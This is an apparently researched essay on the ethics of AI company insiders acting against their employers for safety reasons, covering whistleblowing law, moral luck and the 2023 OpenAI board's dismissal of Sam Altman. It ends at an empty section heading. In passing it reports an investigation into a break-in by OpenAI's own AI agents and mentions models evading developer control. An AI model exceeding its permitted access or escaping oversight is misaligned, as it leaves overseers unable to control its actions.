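# When AI Company Insiders Act Alone for Safety: Uncertain Outcomes, Duty and Integrity

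## Which acts by insiders are in question, and in what terms are they judged?

Insiders at AI companies sometimes act against their own organisation because they think it is endangering others. An insider here is an employee, executive or board member with access or powers that outsiders lack. Some insiders have resigned publicly, some have taken their concerns to officials or journalists, and one company's board removed its chief executive without warning. An insider who discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to stop it is a whistleblower, though not all such acts involve disclosure. The moral question is whether these acts can be right when the insider cannot be sure of the consequences.

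Suppose a safety researcher's company is six weeks from starting a large training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. The plan relies on a method that will probably make the model more capable and its reasoning harder to monitor. She thinks there is a real chance the company will end up with a system it cannot control. Her managers have read the plan and her memo about it, and they disagree with her.

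She is invented, but her situation is plausible. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Some insiders thought researchers could still work out how to control the most advanced models. Others wanted the companies to stop training new ones altogether, and several employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety. In response, an Anthropic spokesperson pointed to a recent model whose training the company had delayed for security reasons, and an OpenAI spokesperson described new safety requirements that could slow releases. Because the sources are anonymous, the article is better evidence that the disagreement exists than of who is right. It does suggest that the researcher's managers may be well-meaning and sensible.

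### What the researcher can do

She can object internally, in a meeting, a second memo or an anonymous channel if the company has one. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, wants staff to do this loudly, and argues that it works partly because companies worry about keeping and hiring talent. She can also refuse a task, such as working on this run, while keeping the rest of her job, though somebody else will probably do the work.

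An insider can resign quietly or with a public statement. David Robinson made his departure from OpenAI's safety team public, writing in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The choice doesn't depend only on temperament, since a departing employee may have signed an agreement never to criticise the company, or may stand to lose money by refusing to sign one.

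An insider can report the danger to a regulator or give documents to the press. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, drawing on its writer's work with many whistleblowers, reports that they usually raise a concern informally more than once, and that almost all then try an official channel before they approach the media. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), thirteen current and former employees of AI companies endorsed a similar order. They accepted that staff should first use an anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent expert body, if an adequate process exists. If none does, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public.

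Another such act is covert underperformance, in which an insider stays in the job but secretly does it badly to slow the organisation down. The researcher might let a safety evaluation run three weeks late, or have her team pursue an approach she knows will fail, and then blame the difficulty of the work.

Suppose instead that one of the company's directors shares her fear and persuades a majority of the board to dismiss the chief executive, as the company's rules allow. Nobody tells the staff, investors or business partners until after the vote.

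### Open, authorised, reversible

This list runs roughly from mild to drastic, but that order is a poor guide to how much justification each act needs. Three questions are a better guide: whether the act is open or concealed, whether the person's role or the law authorises it, and whether anyone can undo it.

| Act | Open or concealed? | Authorised by role or law? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
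| Objecting internally | Open, though a channel may hide her name | Yes | Yes |
| Refusing a task | Open | Depends on her contract and her manager | Yes, she can take the task back |
| Resigning quietly | Open exit, private reason | Yes | Rarely, and she loses her access |
| Resigning with a public statement | Open | The exit, yes; the statement depends on what she signed | No |
| Reporting to a regulator | Often hidden from the company, open to the official | In California, for some staff and some dangers | In part |
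| Giving documents to the press | Source usually hidden, content public | Usually not | No |
| Covert underperformance | Concealed | No | She can stop, but lost weeks stay lost |
| Board vote without warning | Hidden until the announcement | Yes | On paper |

How open an act is depends on what the insider hides and from whom. An anonymous report to the board hides only the insider's name, and the warning still reaches the people who can act on it. An insider who covertly underperforms hides the act itself, so nobody can respond to it or correct it.

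The law can authorise a disclosure that a manager has forbidden. California's SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the most powerful models, bars those developers from stopping or punishing certain disclosures. The statute, as published on FindLaw, lists the permitted recipients as the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and a colleague in a similar safety role who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists. The protection for reporting catastrophic risks extends only to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear exactly who belongs to this group, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The researcher probably does. The dangers covered include a model that evades its developer's control, if she has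 reasonable cause to believe that it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Elsewhere in the United States she might have less protection, since a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers was still pending in early November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

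Sometimes the parties disagree about whether an act was authorised. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR, an outside organisation investigating a break-in by OpenAI's own AI agents. He wrote in a post that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). OpenAI's research leaders replied in a note that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that raising safety concerns had nothing to do with the dismissals (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

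Whether the three researchers acted openly is also disputed. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to an outside researcher, partly through disappearing messages. All three deny breaking any rules. Korbak says his contact with METR was ordinary work, while the company says the three committed a serious breach. OpenAI has not said exactly what the breach was, so outsiders have no good way to tell which account is right.

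The third test matters more the less certain the insider is. If the researcher's memo turns out to be mistaken, the result is an awkward meeting, but if she leaked the training plan by mistaken judgment, competitors have it and the leak can't be undone. Keeping quiet can also be irreversible if the run produces what she fears. But the company could still halt the run midway, or finish it and lock the model away, and she and her managers disagree partly about how much that should reassure her. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

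### Two senses of "unilateral"

People call all of these acts unilateral, and the word has two senses. An act can be unilateral because the organisation never agreed to it, as when the researcher copies documents for a reporter. It can also be unilateral because someone with the authority to act left out others who had a stake in the decision or were equally well placed to make it.

OpenAI's board acted unilaterally only in the latter sense when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. According to OpenAI's summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, the board acted "within its broad discretion" but also "without advance notice to key stakeholders". The vote was legally the company's own decision, but a few people made it, and the staff and partners it affected had no vote and no warning.

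The distinction matters because the two complaints have different remedies. If the researcher lacks permission, she can look for a channel that her role or the law allows, such as the Attorney General. Using a permitted channel does not make up for a failure to consult. Suppose that five colleagues have read the same training plan, share some of her worry, and have each decided that a report would do more harm than good. Her report to the Attorney General may be lawful, but it still overrides their decisions. To remedy that failure, she would have to talk to them first, and perhaps give their judgement some weight against her own.

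### Consequences and duties

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right or wrong only because of its consequences, or because of the consequences of the rule behind it. A consequentialist would ask whether things go better if the researcher leaks the plan than if she does not. Her promise of confidentiality matters only through the effects of keeping or breaking it, such as whether companies keep showing their plans to safety staff.

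She does not know what those effects will be, so she has to weigh the possibilities. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a leak might have a 10% chance of stopping the run, which she values at 100, and a 90% chance of only leading managers to shut the safety team out of future planning, which she values at −8. The expected value is 0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × (−8) = 2.8, so leaking is better than doing nothing, which she values at 0. If the chance of success is 5% instead, the expected value is 5 − 7.6 = −2.6, and doing nothing is better. These numbers are made up, but a real decision could also depend on a difference of five percentage points, and it is hard to see how she could measure her chances that precisely.

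Deontology is the view that duties require some acts and forbid others, and that good consequences do not automatically override those duties. The researcher promised to keep the company's secrets, but she may also owe a warning to the people the run endangers. A deontologist has to decide which duty takes priority, and it need not be the duty to the employer.

A constraint is a duty not to do a certain kind of thing, such as lying, even when doing it would bring about more good. If there is a constraint against deceiving colleagues, covert underperformance is wrong for the researcher even if it is the only way to delay the run by a month. Many deontologists allow that enough good at stake can outweigh a constraint, so the question is then how much is enough.

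The two views often agree. Neither gives much reason to object to a well-argued memo, for example. They differ on an act that would probably work but wrongs someone, and on an act that keeps the researcher from doing wrong but changes nothing.

### Integrity and trustworthiness

"Integrity" covers two things that can conflict. Personal integrity is acting by one's deepest commitments. Trustworthiness is keeping agreements and being honest, so that others can rely on a person even when they disagree with her.

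Suppose the researcher joined the company to make AI safe, and has told herself for years that she would never stand by while it took a reckless risk. She has also signed a confidentiality agreement, and last month she promised her manager that she would not go outside the company before the board had heard her. The board meets in two weeks. Unable to bear the wait, she sends the training plan to a reporter that night. In leaking it she acts on what she cares about most, which serves her personal integrity. But she also breaks two promises, and her manager, who dealt with her in good faith, has learned not to rely on her word. If she had waited for the board to hear her, then resigned and explained her reasons in public without revealing anything confidential, she could have kept both her promises and her personal integrity.

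Whose trust is at stake also matters. Both sides appealed to trust in the dispute over the three dismissals. OpenAI's research leaders said, in a note carried by Financial Express, that the company needed a high degree of trust to do its work. The dismissed researchers' view, as The Indian Express summarised it, was that advanced AI can be developed safely only if researchers can work closely with each other and with independent experts in an environment built on trust. The company seems to have meant that staff must keep its secrets, while the researchers had in mind a workplace where people can speak frankly, including to outsiders. An insider can be trustworthy towards her employer but useless to auditors who depend on her candour, and the reverse is also possible.

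### What makes AI cases hard

In a more familiar kind of whistleblowing, an engineer finds that the company has falsified a test result. Unlike the researcher, the engineer can point to an act that has already happened, a document that proves it, and a law that forbids it.

The harm she fears is in the future. If she hands over the training plan, it is evidence of what the company intends, but the danger is her own inference from it. LawAI argues that because AI risks are novel and probabilistic, it is extremely difficult to work out exactly what harm might follow, and that this uncertainty may deter people from reporting under SB 53 at all.

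Experts also disagree about how likely such harms are. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) acknowledged this in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, while holding that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm. So neither the researcher nor her managers can settle the question by appeal to authority. Outsiders are in an even worse position because, as Hilton and colleagues complained, the companies hold substantial private information about what their systems can do and how well their protective measures work.

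The conduct she objects to may well be legal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws did little for the 2024 signatories, because those laws protect people who report violations and the risks in question were not yet illegal. Bommasani and colleagues gave the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be plainly risky but break no law. SB 53 has since narrowed that gap. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and an employee can now report a failure to comply with it as a violation of state law. If the company has followed its framework but the researcher thinks the framework is too weak, she has no violation to report. She may still be able to report the danger itself, but LawAI notes that the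 Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken the law.

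## Should an act be judged by its result or by what could be expected?

Suppose the researcher reports the training plan to California's Attorney General. The company postpones the run for four months while outside experts examine the new method and find it harmless. Her report did no good and cost the company a lot of money, so in one sense it was a mistake. But a sensible person who had read the same material might have made the same report.

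An act is right in the fact-relative sense if it is right given all the facts, including those nobody knows yet. It is right in the evidence-relative sense if it is right given the evidence available to the agent. The standard form of objective consequentialism is fact-relative. *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (Hájek, 2024) defines a right action as one that has the best consequences, including long-term ones. By that standard the researcher acted wrongly, although she could not have known it.

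The case for judging her by the evidence she had rests on two premises: people can be guided only by evidence they have, and luck should not change how we judge their actions. If both are true, then whether she acted rightly, or at least whether she deserves blame, depends on her evidence and not on what the experts found later.

### Evidence as a guide

The first premise is hard to deny as a claim about people. Someone who doesn't know whether the method is dangerous can't use the rule "Report the plan if and only if the method is dangerous."

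One objection is that a moral standard can be correct without helping people decide what to do. "A good investment is one that goes up" is true, though nobody can use it to pick shares. Similarly, the right act could be the one with the best consequences even if people need some other rule for making decisions.

Another objection is that expected value may be no easier to follow than actual value. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, and critics complain that nobody can work out which act that is. Some utilitarians respond by using expected utility instead, which is expected value measured in well-being. The philosopher Fred Feldman argues that this doesn't answer the complaint. Insiders would have to estimate the probabilities and values, and they may not be able to do this well enough to act on the result. The evidence-relative standard can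 meet this objection if it requires only an act that is reasonable on the evidence, since people can sometimes see which act that is without a calculation.

The best-known example comes from Frank Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*. A doctor has three drugs for a patient with a skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but the doctor cannot tell which is which.

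To see how the two standards come apart, give partial relief a value of 80, a full cure 100 and death −1000.

| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | −1000 | −450 |
| C | −1000 | 100 | −450 |

The expected value of B is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1000) = −450, and the expected value of C is the same. The doctor should clearly give drug A, despite knowing that it won't produce the best actual result, because either B or C would cure the patient.

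So the doctor ought to do something she knows to be wrong in the fact-relative sense. If she always chose the act most likely to be best, she would kill half her patients, because drug A has no chance of being best and drug B has a 50% chance. If p is her probability that B is the cure, then B is a better choice than A only when 100p − 1000(1 − p) is more than 80, which means p must be above about 98.2%.

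Defenders of fact-relative rightness answer by imagining that the doctor asks a pharmacist, who knows that B is the cure, what she ought to give. The pharmacist will say "B", not "A, given what you know", even though A was the reasonable choice before she asked. The doctor seems to have been asking about the facts all along, and her evidence seems to have mattered only as a way of finding them out. Similarly, a doctor who gave A and later learned which drug was the cure could say "I should have given B" without accusing herself of carelessness.

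The reply is that the phone call changes the doctor's evidence, so B becomes the right choice in both senses once she hangs up. This explains why the pharmacist's advice was good. It doesn't fully explain why his answer seems to have been true before she heard it, so it seems better to keep both senses of "right". One compromise is that people ought to do what is best in fact, but ought to try to do what is best in expectation. This is an odd kind of trying in the doctor's case, since she knows that the choice that is best in expectation won't be the best in fact. Still, a doctor with three bottles and no one to ask has to choose one, and she can only use the evidence-relative standard to do so.

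When insiders are told "you should not have reported", the criticism can therefore mean two different things. If the outside experts say it after four months of tests, they may only mean that the method turned out to be harmless. To criticise the researcher's judgement, they would have to show that her evidence was too weak when she made the report.

### The insider's three options

The researcher could face a choice with the same structure. Suppose she thinks the chief executive is equally likely to be wavering about the run or set on it. If the whole safety team threatened to resign, a wavering chief executive would call off the run, but a determined one would let them go and carry on with nobody left to monitor the model. A leak to the press would bring in outsiders who could stop a determined chief executive, but it would make a wavering one defensive and hurry the run. Her other option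 is to ask the board openly for an outside review, which would probably get her some extra monitoring in either case.

With the values from the drug case, the open request has an expected value of 80 and each drastic act has an expected value of −450. So she should make the request, even though she knows that one of the drastic acts would do more good.

Unlike drug A, a request to the board may not be safe, because the board could ignore it and the run could then end in the disaster she fears. If r is the probability of that, and the disaster is worth −1000, the request has an expected value of 80(1 − r) − 1000r, or 80 − 1080r. At r = 5% this is 26, still far better than the drastic acts. It drops below −450 only when r is more than about 49%. So an insider who thinks disaster is more likely than not if she sticks to modest acts can accept everything Jackson says about the doctor and still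 choose a gamble. Most of the disagreement with her would then be about whether her estimate of r is sensible.

She also has time, which the doctor may not. If she asks the board first, the chief executive's reaction may show which kind of person he is, and she can still resign or leak afterwards. She therefore has a reason to start with the modest act even if it doesn't work. That reason weakens as the six weeks before the run pass, and it disappears if asking would make her lose access to the plan.

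None of this settles whether she may leak, since a deontologist will count the broken promise itself as well as its effects.

### Does luck change the verdict?

The second premise was that luck should not change the verdict. Two researchers at different companies might leak similar plans to newspapers on equally good evidence. The first leak leads to a sober debate and a delay. After the second, a criminal group copies the method from the newspaper's website and uses it to build a dangerous model. Neither researcher could have predicted which outcome would follow. If people should be judged only for what they control, the two deserve the same judgement.

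In the 1970s, the philosopher Thomas Nagel compared two equally reckless drivers, one of whom kills a child who happens to run into the road. People blame that driver much more, and the law punishes him more. Nagel used the term "moral luck" for cases like this, where people judge someone morally for something that depends partly on factors outside that person's control. He thought that this practice and the principle that people should be judged only for what they can control were both deeply rooted, and he offered no easy way to reconcile them.

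Nagel's point is also a problem for the evidence-relative standard, which removes the effect of luck in how things turn out but not of luck in what evidence people have. The researcher knows about the training plan because somebody copied her into an email. A colleague who was on holiday that week never had to decide anything.

Bernard Williams went further in the paper that Nagel was answering. He imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to work in Tahiti. Williams suggested that only success as a painter could justify the choice, and that the painter can't know in advance whether he will succeed. The kind of failure also matters, because if an injury on the journey ends his career, he never finds out whether his project made sense, but if he arrives and turns out to have no gift, the project itself was a mistake. Some insiders seem to think of their own acts in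 this way. A researcher who breaks her word to leak a plan may feel that she will be vindicated if the danger proves real. On Williams's view, her justification would then fail if the plan turned out to be harmless, but not if a war drew attention away from her story.

This is partly right. If her leak harmed people, she would have more to apologise for and might owe them help, but that wouldn't make her more to blame. The driver who killed the child has a death to answer for but was no more reckless than the other driver. Also, nobody can use a justification that arrives five years later to decide what to do now, and it is likely to appeal most to people who are too sure that they will succeed. So it seems reasonable to apply the second premise to blame but not to regret and repair.

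The two premises support only the conclusion that we should judge *blame* by the evidence, which is weaker than what the argument was meant to support. Extending that conclusion to *rightness* also requires assuming that "right" is a word for guiding choices. Jackson's case makes that assumption attractive but doesn't prove it.

### Outcome bias

People who sincerely believe that luck shouldn't affect how they judge a decision may still let it. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which undergraduates read about medical decisions and gambles for money, all made under uncertainty, and learned how they had turned out. In one medical case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the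 operation succeeds, and in another the patient dies.

The first experiment had only 20 participants, who rated such decisions on a seven-point scale from clearly correct to incorrect and inexcusable. The participants understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so they could learn nothing new from the outcome about whether the choice was sensible. Yet across the studies, participants rated the thinking as better or the decision-maker as more competent after a good outcome, or were more willing to let that person decide for them. Baron and Hershey also asked some participants whether outcomes should matter in such ratings. These participants said no, but outcomes still affected their ratings.

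Twenty people is a small sample, and the cases were short written descriptions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment with 692 people recruited online, following a plan they had registered in advance. Each participant in the original experiment rated both good and bad outcomes. In the new one, different people saw different outcomes, so nobody could compare the two versions and even out the ratings. They found the bias again. FORRT's entry for *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, in an atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the study and records it as successful. Although several replications would be better, and none of these participants was judging a whistleblower, the effect is easy to believe.

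In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. That outcome is likely to make his refusal look shrewd. If OpenAI had kept the money, some people would probably call it naive, though he would have known the same amount when he refused.

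However, outcomes are sometimes fair evidence of how careful an insider was. Participants in the experiments knew everything the physician knew, whereas outsiders rarely know what an insider knew. Suppose half of the insiders who give warnings are careful and prove right 60% of the time, while the other half are careless and prove right 20% of the time. If an outsider knows only that a warning proved right, the chance that it came from a careful insider rises from 50% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 75%. If it proved wrong, the chance falls to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.40), or about 33%. An outsider who can read the insider's memo and the documents behind it has much less need to rely on the outcome.

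The shortcut also works badly for warnings that succeed. If the researcher's report leads the company to drop a dangerous method, the disaster never happens, and to outsiders the warning looks much like a false alarm.

### Evidence, decision and execution

When an insider's act goes badly, the fault may lie in the evidence, the decision or the execution. The researcher might have misread the plan and missed a page on monitoring. She might have read it correctly but chosen to leak when a report to the Attorney General would have done as well. Or she might have been right to report but sent a letter too vague for any official to act on. A bad result doesn't show which of these happened, or whether any did. Similarly, if OpenAI's board handled its 2023 announcement badly, that would not show that the directors were wrong to dismiss Altman.

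The evidence-relative standard may seem too lenient towards people who don't bother to find things out. Suppose the researcher could have resolved her worry by spending an hour with the engineer who wrote the monitoring plan, but she never asked. Her report was reasonable given what she had read, but she is still at fault for not asking. In an 1877 essay, W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who stifles his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants, sincerely believing it is safe. Clifford held that the owner was guilty because he had no right to that belief on the evidence before him, and would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

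There are two ways to fit this into the evidence-relative standard. One is to count evidence as available if the agent could easily have got it, which would make the report wrong. The other is to judge the report right on the evidence she had and blame her for the earlier failure to ask. The second seems more accurate, because if she realises on the last evening before the run that she should have asked, and the engineer is out of reach, she still has to decide what to do with what she knows.

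The researcher doesn't have to keep gathering evidence forever. In the drug case, a perfect test of B and C would be worth up to 20, because it would let the doctor give a cure worth 100 instead of relief worth 80. A test that is right 90% of the time would be worth nothing, because even if it pointed to B, B's expected value would be 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−1000) = −10, and the doctor would still give A. So the researcher should look for evidence that could change her choice, if the drawbacks of getting it are not too great. The search may take only an hour, but opening files she has no permission to read is a breach in itself, and pointed questions may alert a manager who then takes away her access.

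### What the law requires a whistleblower to believe

Lawmakers have also had to choose a standard. The main texts for AI companies are California's SB 53, Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act, and a U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Article 87 is a single sentence that applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to infringements of the AI Act, so the EU details in the table come from the directive.

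| | SB 53 (California) | Article 87 (EU) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Safety-risk staff for catastrophic dangers; any employee for violations of law | Current and former workers, contractors, directors, shareholders and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Report about what | Catastrophic danger, or a violation | Infringements of the AI Act | Violations of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or security lapses |
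| Report to whom | Attorney General, federal authority, manager, or colleague able to deal with it | Internal channel or public authority; the public under certain conditions | Regulator, law enforcement, Congress, manager, or colleague able to deal with it |
| Belief required | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when reported | Reasonable belief |
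| Status, December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Applies since 2 August 2026 | Not enacted at last report (5 November) |

The bill's prospects are unclear. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to speed it through by unanimous consent in late September 2026, according to The Legal 500. If it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, somebody will have to reintroduce it in the next one, where Democrats will hold both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may move faster than Congress. They also mention a reworked version of another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would override state AI laws only where those are less strict.

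All three texts use an evidence-relative standard. An insider who turns out to be wrong keeps her protection if her belief was reasonable, and one who guessed right without good grounds may have none. The directive is the most explicit, since it refers to what the person had reason to believe at the time of reporting. SB 53 doesn't require the researcher to believe that a disaster will happen, because the statute, as set out in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of one. If the real risk was 5%, her claim was true even if the run went well. The definition gives no minimum probability, so she has to guess how large a risk counts as material.

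SB 53 also has a weaker standard for one purpose. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, which an employee in a covered safety role may use if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger. To be protected against retaliation, she also needs reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI points out that an employee could use the channel exactly as the law intends, lose her anonymity, get fired, and have no claim under that section because her sincere belief was not well enough supported. Clifford would probably have approved of the stricter standard. But the company chose how much evidence to show her, and an internal channel ought to collect sincere worries even when there is little evidence for them.

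Even a reasonable belief does little to protect an employee if the company can say it fired her for something else. According to FindLaw, once she shows that a protected report probably contributed to her dismissal, SB 53 requires the company to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. The state's Labor Commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which LawAI considers too little to deter a large developer, though the employee can also sue for damages.

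Legislators want people to report dangers early, and few would if they lost their protection whenever the danger failed to appear. That is a good reason for these laws even if rightness depends on the facts, so the laws don't prove that evidence-relative rightness is the correct moral view. Lawmakers also consider results in some cases, since criminal law often punishes a completed crime more severely than a failed attempt.

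The texts differ most on disclosure to the press. Neither the federal bill nor SB 53 includes journalists on its list of recipients. The directive protects a disclosure to the public if the person has already reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, wants a similar rule in the federal bill for cases where other reporting has failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious. Under such a rule, the researcher would need reasonable grounds for her beliefs about the danger of the run and about whether the official channels could still deal with it. A dated memo, with the replies she got, would be evidence for both.

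## Was OpenAI's board justified in dismissing Sam Altman?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Five days later he had the job back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The dismissal is one of the best-documented cases of AI insiders acting on their own judgement, because five of the people involved have since testified under oath.

The board's attempt to remove Altman failed, but that doesn't make it wrong by the evidence-relative standard. Whether it was justified depends on whether the directors had the authority to dismiss him, whether their evidence supported doing so, whether they had a better option, and whether they carried it out competently. People often answer one of these questions and assume the same answer to the others.

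### The dismissal and the return

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. The nonprofit's board oversaw a for-profit company in which Microsoft invested $10 billion that year, but the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making AI benefit humanity. By the autumn the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were outsiders: the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

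Toner testified that the process leading to Altman's dismissal began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about him, according to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) report from the trial. Sutskever had been weighing those concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that removing Altman had not seemed feasible until several board members left and most of those remaining were not obviously friendly with Altman.

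The independent directors asked Sutskever for screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo through a disappearing link because he worried about leaks, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

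Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document on 16 November that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. In public the next day, the directors said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company.

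By Sunday night the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too.

The directors gave in, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Altman testified that he returned at the board's invitation, out of concern for the mission and the people. Under cross-examination, he faced questions about his conditions for returning, which according to California Insider included the old board's removal and Nadella's approval of the new one. He regained his board seat in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale finished reviewing his dismissal.

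### How far to trust the witnesses

Most of the testimony comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and accused it in 2024 of abandoning its charitable purpose. OpenAI won in May 2026, when an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge accepted its finding, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The cut-off dates for his three claims fell in 2021 and 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), so the jury was considering events before Altman's dismissal and did not decide whether the directors were right to dismiss him. Musk said he would appeal.

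Everyone who testified had something at stake. Toner and McCauley were defending their decision to dismiss Altman, and Altman was defending his own conduct. Murati and Sutskever had each founded a competing company, although Sutskever still owned part of OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. Musk's lawyers cited Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

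Statements that witnesses made against their own side therefore deserve extra weight. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone, but he called the process rushed and admitted he had not checked much of what he passed on. Murati said Altman had deceived her. But she also said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports.

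### Was it about safety?

The day after Altman's dismissal, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with the company's safety practices. Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, wrote that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale's later review found that the cause was a loss of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Murati testified that her own complaints were "completely management related".

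McCauley's testimony is harder to fit with this. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said the directors had "buckets of concerns" about Altman's leadership, including lies and resistance to oversight. She also said doubts about the board's control over the company were growing just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Some of the alleged deceptions concerned safety procedures. For example, TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the early deployment of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led to the dismissal. Microsoft had reportedly run that test without approval from the joint board that reviewed releases.

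Murati texted Altman that weekend that the directors did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). If she reported their views accurately, they were thinking about more than his management style.

The directors seem to have dismissed Altman because they could not rely on him to tell them what he was doing, rather than because he was building AI too fast. This mattered more to them because of what he was building. A frank chief executive with the same plans would probably have kept his job. A charity that ran libraries might also have dismissed a dishonest chief executive, though perhaps after a longer inquiry.

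In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi goes further and says Altman's allies spread a false narrative that the board fired him over safety. He is probably right that the firing was not a plot by people who feared human extinction, but McCauley's testimony suggests that the lying seemed intolerable partly because of safety concerns.

The directors complained about what Altman told them in private, but his defenders sometimes pointed to what he said in public. Joshua Achiam (2023), a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a week after the dismissal that Altman had been responsible and candid in public about the risks of AI. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the directors' complaint.

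### Did the board have the authority?

The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, as WilmerHale found. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's lawyers paid at least $300,000, testified that a board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. OpenAI's side had little reason to dispute that. The company's charter also let the directors halt its work on AGI altogether, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Altman himself had said publicly, more than once, that the board could fire him and that this was important.

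McCauley testified that, after the vote, directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup." The word "coup" doesn't fit, because it normally means seizing a power one does not have, and the board already had the power to dismiss Altman. A stronger complaint is that Sutskever waited until the balance of votes favored him. The board had once had nine members, but three of Altman's allies had left without being replaced, and four people then made a decision that a full board might have rejected.

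This makes the decision less representative but still authorised. Altman was a director and had as much say as the others over who filled the empty seats. The waiting is also a weak sign of bad faith, because even a director with excellent evidence would have had to wait if his colleagues would have protected the chief executive regardless.

### Did the evidence support removal?

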